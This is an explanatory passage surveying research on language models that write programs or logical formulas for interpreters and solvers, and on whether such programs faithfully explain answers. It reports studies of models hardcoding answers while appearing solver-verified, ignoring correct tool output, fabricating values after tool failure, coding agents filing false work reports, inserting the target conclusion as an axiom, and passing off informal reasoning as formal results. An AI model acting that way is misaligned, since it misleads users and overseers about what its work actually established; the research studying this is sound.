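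In 2022, language models could often plan a solution but not do the arithmetic. They were usually given *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model writes out its reasoning in words before it answers. If the model writes "5 × 3 = 15", the 15 is a prediction like any other token, and nothing outside the model checks it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that small errors accumulate quickly. If each addition has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting 50 right in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

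### From question to output

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), gave the calculation to a Python interpreter. The method has three steps:

1. The prompt opens with a few worked examples, each a question followed by a short program that solves it. The examples leave out the final answers, because the model is not supposed to produce one.
2. The new question comes next, and the model continues the text with a program.
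3. The interpreter runs the program, and its result is the answer.

One of the questions is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. A slightly shortened program for the money she has left is:

```
money_initial = 23
money_spent = 5 * 3
money_left = money_initial - money_spent
```

Neither the 15 nor the 8 appears in the program. A solution in words would go through the same steps, but the model would have to produce both numbers itself.

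Chen and colleagues published almost the same method shortly afterwards. Their programs could also call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a problem about an unknown interest rate, the program named the unknown, set up a cubic equation and used SymPy to solve it. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the model tended to write its reasoning as comments, which Python ignores, so the researchers lowered the probability of the `#` sign that opens a comment. For some problems, the model had to complete the answer from the program's output. In a question about two trains, the program calculated that they would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then had to convert this into a time of day.

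### Where the improvement came from

Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on 13 tasks. Eight were sets of school-level word problems, and the others involved coloured objects, a table of penguins, dates, counting and repeating words. Codex scored higher on all 13 when it wrote programs than when it wrote out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a standard set of 1,319 word problems, it scored 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with written-out reasoning.

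About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. A harder version replaces one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy with written-out reasoning dropped to 23.1% on this version, while programs still solved 61.2% of the questions. In 16 of 25 cases compared, the reasoning in words was nearly identical for the small and the large number, so the model usually had the same plan and failed at the arithmetic.

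One of these questions asks how many of the 75 cars at a bumper-car rink are yellow. The new version has 9,318,738 red cars but still 75 in total. Codex set up the right subtraction but got −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. An interpreter would have returned the correct result without raising an error, even though a rink can't have a negative number of cars.

The harder test slightly favours programs, because most of its reference answers came from rerunning PAL's programs for the original questions with the new number. A program that had answered the original question correctly only by luck could have produced a wrong reference answer. Gao and colleagues checked 25 of the programs by hand and found them all correct, and such a bias could hardly explain a 38-point gap.

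Other variants separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it:

| What Codex wrote | Who calculated | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Codex | 19.7% |
| Reasoning in words | Codex | 65.6% |
| A program and its predicted output | Codex | 23.2% |
| A one-line expression | Python | 47.8% |
| A program in several steps | Python | 72.0% |

Neither the program format nor the interpreter alone explains the improvement. The program helped little when Codex had to work out its result. When Python did the calculation, a single expression, like the one for the bakery, still scored far below a program in several steps. Using a calculator to correct the sums in written-out reasoning added only 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 for PAL. Chen and colleagues also found little benefit from a calculator, which they attribute to the rigid way it was applied to finished text.

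The test with meaningless variable names reveals the most about what the model contributes. When the prompts used single letters in place of names such as `money_left`, the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in words in the same comparison. Adding explanatory comments raised it to 69.0%. Python ignores comments and runs the same way whatever the variables are called, so the words must have helped Codex choose the right operations. The method also requires a model that can program. An early model trained mainly on prose, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with reasoning in words and 8.6% with programs.

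### Lines that Python cannot run

Some steps are hard to write as code. One of PAL's counting questions lists furniture, fridges and food, and asks how many vegetables there are. The example program lists the vegetables with their quantities, and Python only adds them up. The person or model writing such a program decides what counts as a vegetable, but a reader can at least see the list and object to it.

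*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model leave such decisions until the program runs. The program may call functions that nobody has written, such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`. Python tries each line in turn and records the new values of the variables. If a line causes an error, the system gives the language model the question, the earlier lines and the recorded values, and the model writes what the values should be after that line. Python then continues with the next line.

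In a three-line example, the program sets a counter to 0, adds `is_sarcastic('you don't say')`, and then adds 1. Python executes the first and last lines, and the language model decides that the remark is sarcastic, so the result is 2.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them, this mixture scored 84%, compared with 72% for reasoning in words. Python alone scored 48%, because many of the programs could not run. Having the language model execute every line scored 57%, or 63% if the model also kept a record of the variables. The mixture's advantage over reasoning in words came from the algorithmic tasks, and the two methods did about equally well on tasks that were mainly about language.

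Chain of Code makes learned and designed components harder to separate, because the model helps run the program. Another of its examples counts the fruit among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and gets 7. The loop and the addition are easy to read, but the program doesn't contain the rule that excluded the pepper, which a botanist would have counted. The model applied that rule during the run. Any line that raises an error is passed to the model, so a misspelt function name or a division by zero can also produce a plausible value where ordinary Python would have stopped. A reader needs a log of the run to find out which lines the model executed.

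Later systems make these handovers explicit. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model works in a Python session with a function called `llm_query`, which sends a text to a language model and returns the reply. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Anyone can find the learned steps in such a program by searching for the function's name, though one line inside a loop may run many of them. One of the prompts recommends 200 calls for a job that could have taken 1,000.

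### Models that calculate well without help

Codex is long obsolete, and current models are much better at arithmetic. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing intermediate steps, but even frontier models can't handle five digits this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits and that every model failed at fifteen.

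Developers also train models to use an interpreter while reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe ReTool, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when it needs a tool and when it can solve a problem from what it already knows. In PAL, the researchers decided that Python would do the calculating, and Python's result was the answer. A model trained to use an interpreter decides for itself whether to run code, reads the output and then writes the answer, so it learns both when to delegate and how to word the answer.

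In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated PAL's comparison of written and executed code on 40 algorithmic tasks with six newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models scored 17.2% when they reasoned in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its result themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. All three methods scored zero on ten of the tasks, including some sorting tasks that these models should be able to program, so the test itself may have been faulty, and the gap between the methods is more informative than the scores.

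Tong and colleagues also break this gap down. Let C be the event that a program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model gets the result of such a program wrong, and r the chance that it reaches the right answer despite a faulty program. The advantage of running the code is then

P(C) · e − P(not C) · r = 33.1% − 1.6% = 31.5 percentage points.

The second term is the loss from delegating execution to Python. A model that works through its own faulty program may notice the mistake or ignore the program, whereas Python runs it as written. In this experiment, such recoveries by the model were rare.

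Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when reasoning in words and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 52.7% to 77.5%, but these figures are not directly comparable because they come from 330 and 138 answers, respectively.

Running code can still be a very large advantage when a calculation is long. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first terms of a hidden logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the next term. A model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that out. More terms make the calculation longer but require no new ideas. With 15 known terms and no code, Sol 5.6 solved all 10 problems and Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 255 terms, Sol solved 1 out of 100 and Opus solved 0, about what guessing would achieve. When they could run code, Sol solved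 44 of the 46 problems it completed and Opus solved 49 of 50.

The researchers then checked whether the improvement came from writing code or from running it. They let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the successful program in view, switched off execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

Results on competition mathematics are more mixed. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested models on problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Access to an interpreter raised accuracy from 45.1% to 64.4% for o4-mini and from 67.5% to 71.9% for GPT-5, but only from 45.4% to 45.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while logical gaps and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all the models. For example, a model might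 run a correct numerical search for the smallest value of an expression and report the result without proving that no smaller value exists. The evidence on reasoning quality is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because GPT-5 was the judge and preferred the solutions written without an interpreter by only 52.4% to 47.6% on average.

How much code helps also depends on the type of task. *E-Bench* (2026) measured its effect on 11 models in multi-step tasks modelled on real products. Code helped most with collecting complete data, filtering by several conditions and adding up the results. It helped less when the hard part was picking the right item for a later step or the exact threshold to apply. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), code helped least with geometry out of four types of mathematical problem.

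### What the interpreter guarantees

Gao and colleagues call the interpreter "correct by construction, given the right program". This claim is much weaker than Green's, because it covers only running the program, not writing it. The guarantee is that a working interpreter carries out each operation as written, in the order the program specifies. "As written" means according to Python's rules, under which `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, because Python stores most decimal fractions approximately.

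The model still chooses which numbers to take from the question, which operations to apply to them and which cases to cover. Of the programs that failed in an experiment by Tong and colleagues, about 9% contained a syntax error, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. Software can detect all three kinds of failure. The other 70% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer.

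## Executed programs as explanations of a model's answer

A program that runs successfully but returns a wrong answer can still show where that answer came from. The expression `12*24+37` fully accounts for the bakery's 325, including the mistake. On this basis, some researchers argue that when a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the program is guaranteed to be a true explanation of the answer, while reasoning in words has no such guarantee.

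### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A *faithful* explanation of an answer matches the process that produced it. A *plausible* explanation is one that people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg described a more serious case, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive.

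Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by reading it, because anyone who could judge it would already know how the model reasoned and would not need an explanation. They add that explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

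Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that even when every written step is correct and consistent with the answer, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used those steps or added them to an answer it reached in some other way.

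### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, nothing forces the answer to follow from the written steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from an earlier paper, where a model wrote out its reasoning for a word problem and then answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in that reasoning. Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the written reasoning produce the answer.

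Their method has two stages. In *translation*, a language model turns the question into a mixture of comments and code. The comments break the question into smaller ones and note which depend on which. In *problem solving*, a deterministic solver, one that always returns the same result for the same program, runs the code and produces the answer. This is close to PAL, but Lyu and colleagues wanted explanations more than accuracy, and they used several formal languages besides Python. For a robot that has to clear up a spilled drink, for instance, the model writes only the goal, in a planning language called PDDL, and a planner finds the actions. For a story about Gabrielle, her daughter Dorothy and Dorothy's son Vincent, the model writes down the two stated relationships, and a small engine applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

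The method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. The relative improvement was 6.3% on word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on family relationships. Lyu and colleagues called the method faithful by construction in an earlier version of the paper. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. The system gives the user the program's output as its answer, without changing it.
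2. The solver is deterministic, so the program fixes the output.
3. The model cannot influence the answer except through the program.

If all three hold, the program is the true cause of the answer, and a reader who follows the program follows the process that produced the answer. The program need not be correct, and Lyu and colleagues point out that their method exposes the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate problems for logic solvers, uses "faithful" differently and guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. That extra condition concerns whether the model mistranslated the question, which is separate from whether the program caused the answer.

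Jacovi and Goldberg advise against trusting any claim of built-in interpretability until someone has tested it, and parts of this method do fall outside the guarantee. The solver ignores the comments, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to agree with the code. A reader who cannot program and relies on the comments is therefore reading the merely plausible part of the explanation. The model may also supply facts itself. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, it wrote down a density for each, and the solver only compared the two numbers. The program shows which densities the model used but not where it got them.

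### A program that prints 42

Suppose a model arrives at the answer 42 in a way nobody can observe, then writes `print(42)`. The program's output is the answer, Python is deterministic, and the model has no other influence on what the user receives. But the program doesn't explain how the model arrived at 42.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements for written reasoning. The reasoning should be *sufficient* to determine the answer, *necessary* in that changing it changes the answer, and *complete* in that it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. The program `print(42)` is sufficient and necessary but not complete, because it contains none of the facts in the question. If the user had added "I think it's 42", that hint might have determined the answer, and the program would look the same.

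Most programs are less extreme. The bakery's model could have written `12*24-37`, `288-37` or `print(251)`, and all three give 251. With the full expression, a reader can change 37 to 40 and learn that three more unsold rolls would have lowered the answer to 248. The same change works in `288-37`, but the model has already done the multiplication, so the reader cannot see what an extra tray would do. `print(251)` contains only the answer, so the reader cannot test either change. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and it is useful to grade programs in a similar way, by how much of the work between question and answer they do.

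### Solving the problem before writing the program

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a long text in which they work on a problem before replying. A model asked for a program can therefore solve the problem in its trace before writing the program. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how it affects the program.

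They used 100 problems from each of four datasets: arranging a meeting between busy calendars, planning a day of visits to friends in different places, solving logic grid puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote programs for every problem in two languages. The first was ordinary Python, in which the model has to design the search for a solution. In the second, the model only states the conditions and a solver does the searching. The second language was PDDL for the blocks and, for the other datasets, Python code that passes the conditions to a solver called Z3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used one language per dataset, for a total of 2,000 traces with their programs across the three models. The researchers chose these models because the companies behind Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini provide at most a summary of the trace.

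Amonkar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about seating Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The model is supposed to express these conditions in code, and the solver is supposed to find a seating. If the model concludes in its trace that Ann must take chair 1, it has started on the solver's work. They call this *solver-like behaviour* and define it as assigning, testing or ruling out values for the unknowns. Restating the conditions or planning the code does not count.

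Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the solver-like passages alone contained a complete answer. The prompts for Python and Z3 told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it in prose.

The researchers then compared each program with its trace and gave it one of four labels. For the seating puzzle, the labels would apply as follows:

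- *Hardcoded*: the program prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" without computing it.
- *Partly fixed*: the program searches for a seating, but the model has written Ann into chair 1 because the trace put her there.
- *Steered*: the program searches under all the conditions, but in an order that makes it find the trace's seating before the other valid one, "Ann, Cy, Bob".
- *Independent*: the program searches under all the conditions and takes nothing from the trace.

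A restriction copied from the question does not count as inherited, so an independent program may still keep Cy out of chair 1.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of their answer from the trace. The table shows how each kind of program performed when the trace's answer was wrong.

| Label | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | 0 of 19 |
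| Partly fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

A hardcoded program repeats any mistake in the trace, while an independent one may avoid it. Even so, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the question and carried that misreading into both the trace and the program, though the researchers also acknowledge that their labelling may have missed subtler ways in which programs inherited from the trace.

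Scoring the outputs cannot distinguish these kinds of program, because a program that searches for the right answer and finds it produces the same text as one that simply prints it. When the trace's answer was right, each kind of program was correct at least 93% of the time, and all 26 hardcoded ones passed. Programs that special-case their tests can pass for the same reason.

Someone who only wants a valid meeting time may not care whether the program computed it or the model hardcoded it, since a proposed time is easy to check against the calendars. Planning visits to as many friends as possible is different, because checking that an itinerary allows enough travel time does not show that no other itinerary includes more friends. A program that searches every possibility can show this. If the program only prints a hardcoded answer, the user is relying on the model's own reasoning, even though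 the answer appears to have a solver's guarantee.

GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs, all of them in Python for the visits to friends, so the 9% is not a general rate for language models. The language model Gemma 4 did most of the labelling. Its labels agreed on 103 of 110 paragraphs with those of a human who had not seen them, but a person checked the program labels for only 40 programs and could see Gemma's evidence.

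The choice of language affected how much of a trace was solver-like more than the choice of model did. In the task about visits to friends, solver-like passages made up 38% of the average trace when the model had to write a search in Python, and less than 20% when Z3 did the searching. Doing more of the solver's work in advance had no detectable effect on whether the program was correct.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

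Amonkar and colleagues also tried to stop the behaviour. Warnings in the prompt reduced the solver-like share of the traces by only about a quarter. One warning reduced GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs from 40 to 0, but its partly fixed programs for the same task rose from 11 to 15. Another warning reduced them to 1 and 7. The model had stopped printing the itinerary, but it still sometimes wrote an order of visits into the program that it had already chosen in the trace. Putting five problems in one prompt shortened all the reasoning, not just the solver-like part, and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

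Removing the values from the question worked much better. The question contained `Person1` instead of a name, `T1` instead of a clock time and `D1` instead of a duration, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The researchers shuffled the numbering so that `T1` was not necessarily earlier than `T2`. Solver-like text fell by 97%, from an average of 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy of GPT-OSS's Python programs for the visits to friends rose from 66% to 82%, partly because programs that had inherited a wrong answer now had to compute the answer themselves. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, at least partly because it kept returning to the missing values, while GPT-OSS's became 31% shorter.

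This rules out `print(42)`, because a model that has never seen the values cannot know the answer. The program has to work for values the model did not have, so it shows how the answer depends on them, as `12*24-37` does for the unsold rolls. The researchers tested the method with two models on the two scheduling datasets. The method applies only where someone can separate the values from the structure of the problem. In the question about the pear, for example, the model could not supply a density if the word "pear" were hidden.

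### Retelling the result

The argument for faithfulness also depends on the user receiving the program's output unchanged. Many systems instead pass the output back to a language model, which writes the reply. Logic-LM, for example, uses either a language model or fixed rules to turn the solver's result into ordinary language.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this step separately. A solver decided whether a logical formula could be true, a separate check confirmed the verdict, and a language model only had to report it. Under neutral conditions, four of the five small open models made no mistakes, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, made four. When misleading text accompanied the verdict, all five sometimes reported the opposite. In many of these replies, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly but then drew the wrong conclusion from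 it, so checking only the repeated verdict would have missed the error. Warnings in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Huang and Deng recommend using ordinary code instead of the model to turn the verdict into the answer, which is possible whenever the verdict settles the question.

Models can also disregard a program's result when nothing in the prompt is misleading. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that alternate between reasoning and running code. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from ignoring a correct result. In such cases the code does not explain the answer.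 Always accepting the output would also lead to errors, since some programs are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore told the model to accept the result only when it had assigned high probabilities to the tokens of its code, and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

Sometimes the tool returns no usable result for the model to report. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could obtain only through a tool call, such as an account balance, then made every call fail. In 14.1% of its replies, the model either presented a value that the tool had not properly supplied or gave a false reason for having none. It never did this when the tool returned an error status, but did so 45.3% of the time when the tool returned a success status with the value blacked out. Adding a sentence to the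 prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also found fewer unsupported claims when models had to report their evidence in a fixed structure.

Agents have more to misreport when jobs are longer. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of disputed reports, one agent stated that a project's list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but it had added 4, and the directory listing showed 10. Another agent reported "Done" after its changes passed 225 tests, but it had sent them to the wrong place and had not fulfilled the user's request.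 The executed commands and their outputs were accurate in both cases, but the report would have misled a user who read nothing else.

### From the question to the program

If a program computes the answer rather than just printing it, a reader who sees the program and its actual output can follow every step from one to the other. But `12*24+37` does not show why the model added the returned rolls instead of subtracting them. Lyu and colleagues accept this limit and say they do not claim that the translation stage is interpretable.

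The reasoning trace between the question and the program is readable, but it is chain-of-thought reasoning, with none of the guarantees that execution provides. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, when the trace contained a complete answer and an independent program printed one, the two answers matched 88% of the time. That agreement does not establish that the trace led the model to write the program as it did.

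If someone asks the model why it wrote `12*24+37`, it may reply that it took the returned rolls for extra stock. That could be true, but the reply is newly generated text, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, and running the expression again cannot confirm it. A better test would be to reword the question so that the rolls are clearly unsold, ask for a new program several times, and see whether the plus sign disappears. A change would show that the wording matters, but not how the model gets from the wording to the sign.

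## Translation fidelity: restating a request for a solver or a database

The expression `12*24+37` is a bad translation of the bakery question. *Translation fidelity* is how well an artifact preserves the meaning of the request it translates. Many papers also call this faithfulness, but it is different from the faithfulness of an explanation.

A bad translation is harder to spot when a language model turns a page of rules into logical formulas, or a question about a company's sales into a database query.

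### Formulas for a solver

*Logic-LM* is one of three systems from 2023 that established the approach later systems followed. Its language model rewrites a problem in one of four formal languages, chosen by problem type, and a matching solver finds the answer. For example, "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, where each book has a position from 1 to 5.

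*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only first-order logic, the standard notation for statements about all or some things of a kind. The model translates the premises and a possible conclusion into this notation, and a theorem prover labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain. Because the model may write different formulas each time, the system does this ten times and takes the most common label.

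In *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model writes only the conditions of a problem, such as x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, rather than the steps of a calculation, as in PAL. The solver Z3 then finds the values. On word problems that involve several equations, SatLM scored 69.4%, compared with 43.4% for programs like PAL's. On ordinary word problems, the two methods did about equally well.

Ye and colleagues also state exactly what the solver guarantees. Let Φ be the facts in the text and Q the quantity the user asks for, and let Φ̂ and Q̂ be the model's translations of them. The solver looks for an answer a such that

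∀V (Φ̂ ⇒ Q̂ = a)

or, in words, Q̂ equals a for all values of the variables V that make Φ̂ true. Any answer it finds is therefore correct for Φ̂ and Q̂. The answer is correct for the user's question only if Φ̂ and Q̂ mean the same as Φ and Q, and the proof does not cover that.

The solver helps most with long chains of reasoning. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles about facts and rules, LINC raised GPT-4's accuracy to 98.3%, and it stayed near that level however many steps a proof needed. When the models wrote the formulas but drew the conclusion themselves, they did no better than when they answered directly. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more natural English, translation errors offset the solver's gains in reasoning. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% with chain-of-thought reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance.

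### Only members may enter

Suppose a club has the rule "Only members may enter", and Dana is a member whom the club has suspended. A correct translation of the rule is

∀x (MayEnter(x) → Member(x))

which means that anyone who may enter is a member. A model might write the arrow the wrong way round:

∀x (Member(x) → MayEnter(x))

This means that every member may enter. Given that Dana is a member, the solver proves that Dana may enter. The proof is valid, but the conclusion is false. With the correct formula, the solver would have returned "uncertain", because the rule makes membership necessary for entry but not sufficient.

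The reversed rule also loses a conclusion. The correct formula implies that Eve may not enter if she is not a member, but the reversed one does not. Both formulas are grammatical, so a syntax check would accept either.

In classical logic, removing an axiom never makes anything new provable, so a translation that only omits information can lose conclusions but cannot lead to a false proof. Olausson and colleagues found several errors of this kind. One problem included the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula specified that Harry was a person. In another problem, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover could not derive that the man was German. Such errors help explain why LINC gave fewer definite answers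 than chain-of-thought reasoning but was right more often when it gave one.

Errors that change or add something are more dangerous. In *Logic-LM*, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put two people in the wrong order. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists many other errors, including "some" in place of "all", a dropped condition, a swapped pair of arguments and an axiom with no basis in the text.

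A translation can also be adequate for one purpose but not another. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". A model could translate it with a single property, `PassedSomeExam(x)`, with a relation between students and exams, or with a relation that also includes grades. All three are defensible for that sentence alone. But if the next question is which exam a student passed, the first translation can't be used to answer it, because it doesn't represent individual exams.

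### Formulas that run and formulas that are right

*Logic-LM* reports the share of translations that the solver could run and, of those, the share that led to the right answer. The table gives the figures for GPT-4 on FOLIO and on analytical questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. "Repair" means the model received the solver's error messages and tried again.

| Problems | Translations that ran | Right answers among those |
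|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| FOLIO, after repair | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% |
| LSAT, after repair | 39.8% | 58.8% |

Repair produced more translations that ran, but those translations were no more likely to be right. An error message can point to an undefined variable, but a reversed arrow causes no error. When Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the LSAT questions in *Draft-and-Prune*, a third round of repair raised the share of programs that ran from 97.4% to 97.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 46.9% to 37.3%.

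Even the second measure only approximates translation fidelity, because it scores the answer and not the formulas. Brunello and colleagues point out that incorrect formulas can lead to correct answers. If the club had not suspended Dana, the reversed rule would have led to a true conclusion, and anyone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error.

### Convenient axioms

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof can make the proof easier by choosing convenient axioms. Kim and colleagues call this *formalization gaming*, which they define as a translation error that allows a proof that a correct translation would not. The definition covers such errors whether or not the model intended them.

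Researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models wrote in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. In the first set-up, the model produced the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass. The researchers tried to provoke it into distorting the translation to get a proof accepted by telling it which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false" for each problem. With a correct translation, at most one of these proofs should succeed. In some runs they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

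The models showed little sign of gaming and usually reported failure when they could not prove the requested answer. When they were free to choose, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. Of 124 wrong answers that the researchers classified, 95 used faithful translations. The hint about literal translation raised the share of errors with unfaithful translations from 16% to 35%, but the 35% was only 17 cases.

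In the second set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and a second call then had to supply the proof without changing them. Across three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added invented axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion the model was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. Separating these steps may have encouraged it, since the second call could not send a faulty translation back for correction. It also made the additions easy to find, because ordinary software can compare the axioms before and after.

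DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at this stage. Its errors were in the original translation, which had no earlier version to compare it with. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion follows only if the place is connected with the event. GPT-5 kept them separate, failed to complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then gave its answer as "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence about Tokyo as a statement about the Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. Its reasoning trace included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

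DeepSeek-R1's answer, "true", matched the official one, so it counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used to judge translations, missed the problem. The low rate of gaming measured in the first set-up depends partly on the same judge, so the real rate may be higher.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

Adding an axiom is sometimes right. The problem about Harry, for example, needed one saying that Harry is a person. Contracts are harder because, like the requirements for a cash machine, they leave a lot unstated for the reader to fill in, and it is often unclear which assumptions are acceptable.

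*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement that might follow from it, contradict it or do neither. The researchers relabelled 400 examples according to strict logic, and 89 changed from a definite label to "neutral". In one, the clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. The statement was that the recipient could not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would accept the inference without that condition.

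Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logic. Either the solver Z3 or the model then determined what followed from the formulas. All five models were more accurate without Z3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% without it and 74.5% with it, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.3% and 60.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to unstated assumptions, which the models filled in. Z3 returned "neutral" unless the formulas included those assumptions.

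That is probably only part of the explanation. For some models, much of the translated code never ran, including 23.6% of DeepSeek's, and these failures lowered the solver's score. The labels also followed strict logic, so an assumption should help only when the translation had lost something the clause supported. The published breakdown of Claude's errors also conflicts with its accuracy figures, because it lists fewer mistakes for Z3 than for the model. These problems make the size of the gap less reliable than its direction.

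A second finding matters more to someone who relies on such a system. When asked to classify the statements as a solver would, the models often reported that a statement followed from a clause, or contradicted it, when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because it presents informal reasoning as the result of a formal calculation. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% when programs that failed to run were excluded.

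The model can write unjustified assumptions into the formulas, so running the solver does not keep them out. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation included axioms about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, neither of which the clause mentions. But these assumptions are written down, so a lawyer who reads the formulas can object to them. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the verdict is "neutral", a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and the lawyer would only have to accept or reject those.

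### An order counted twice

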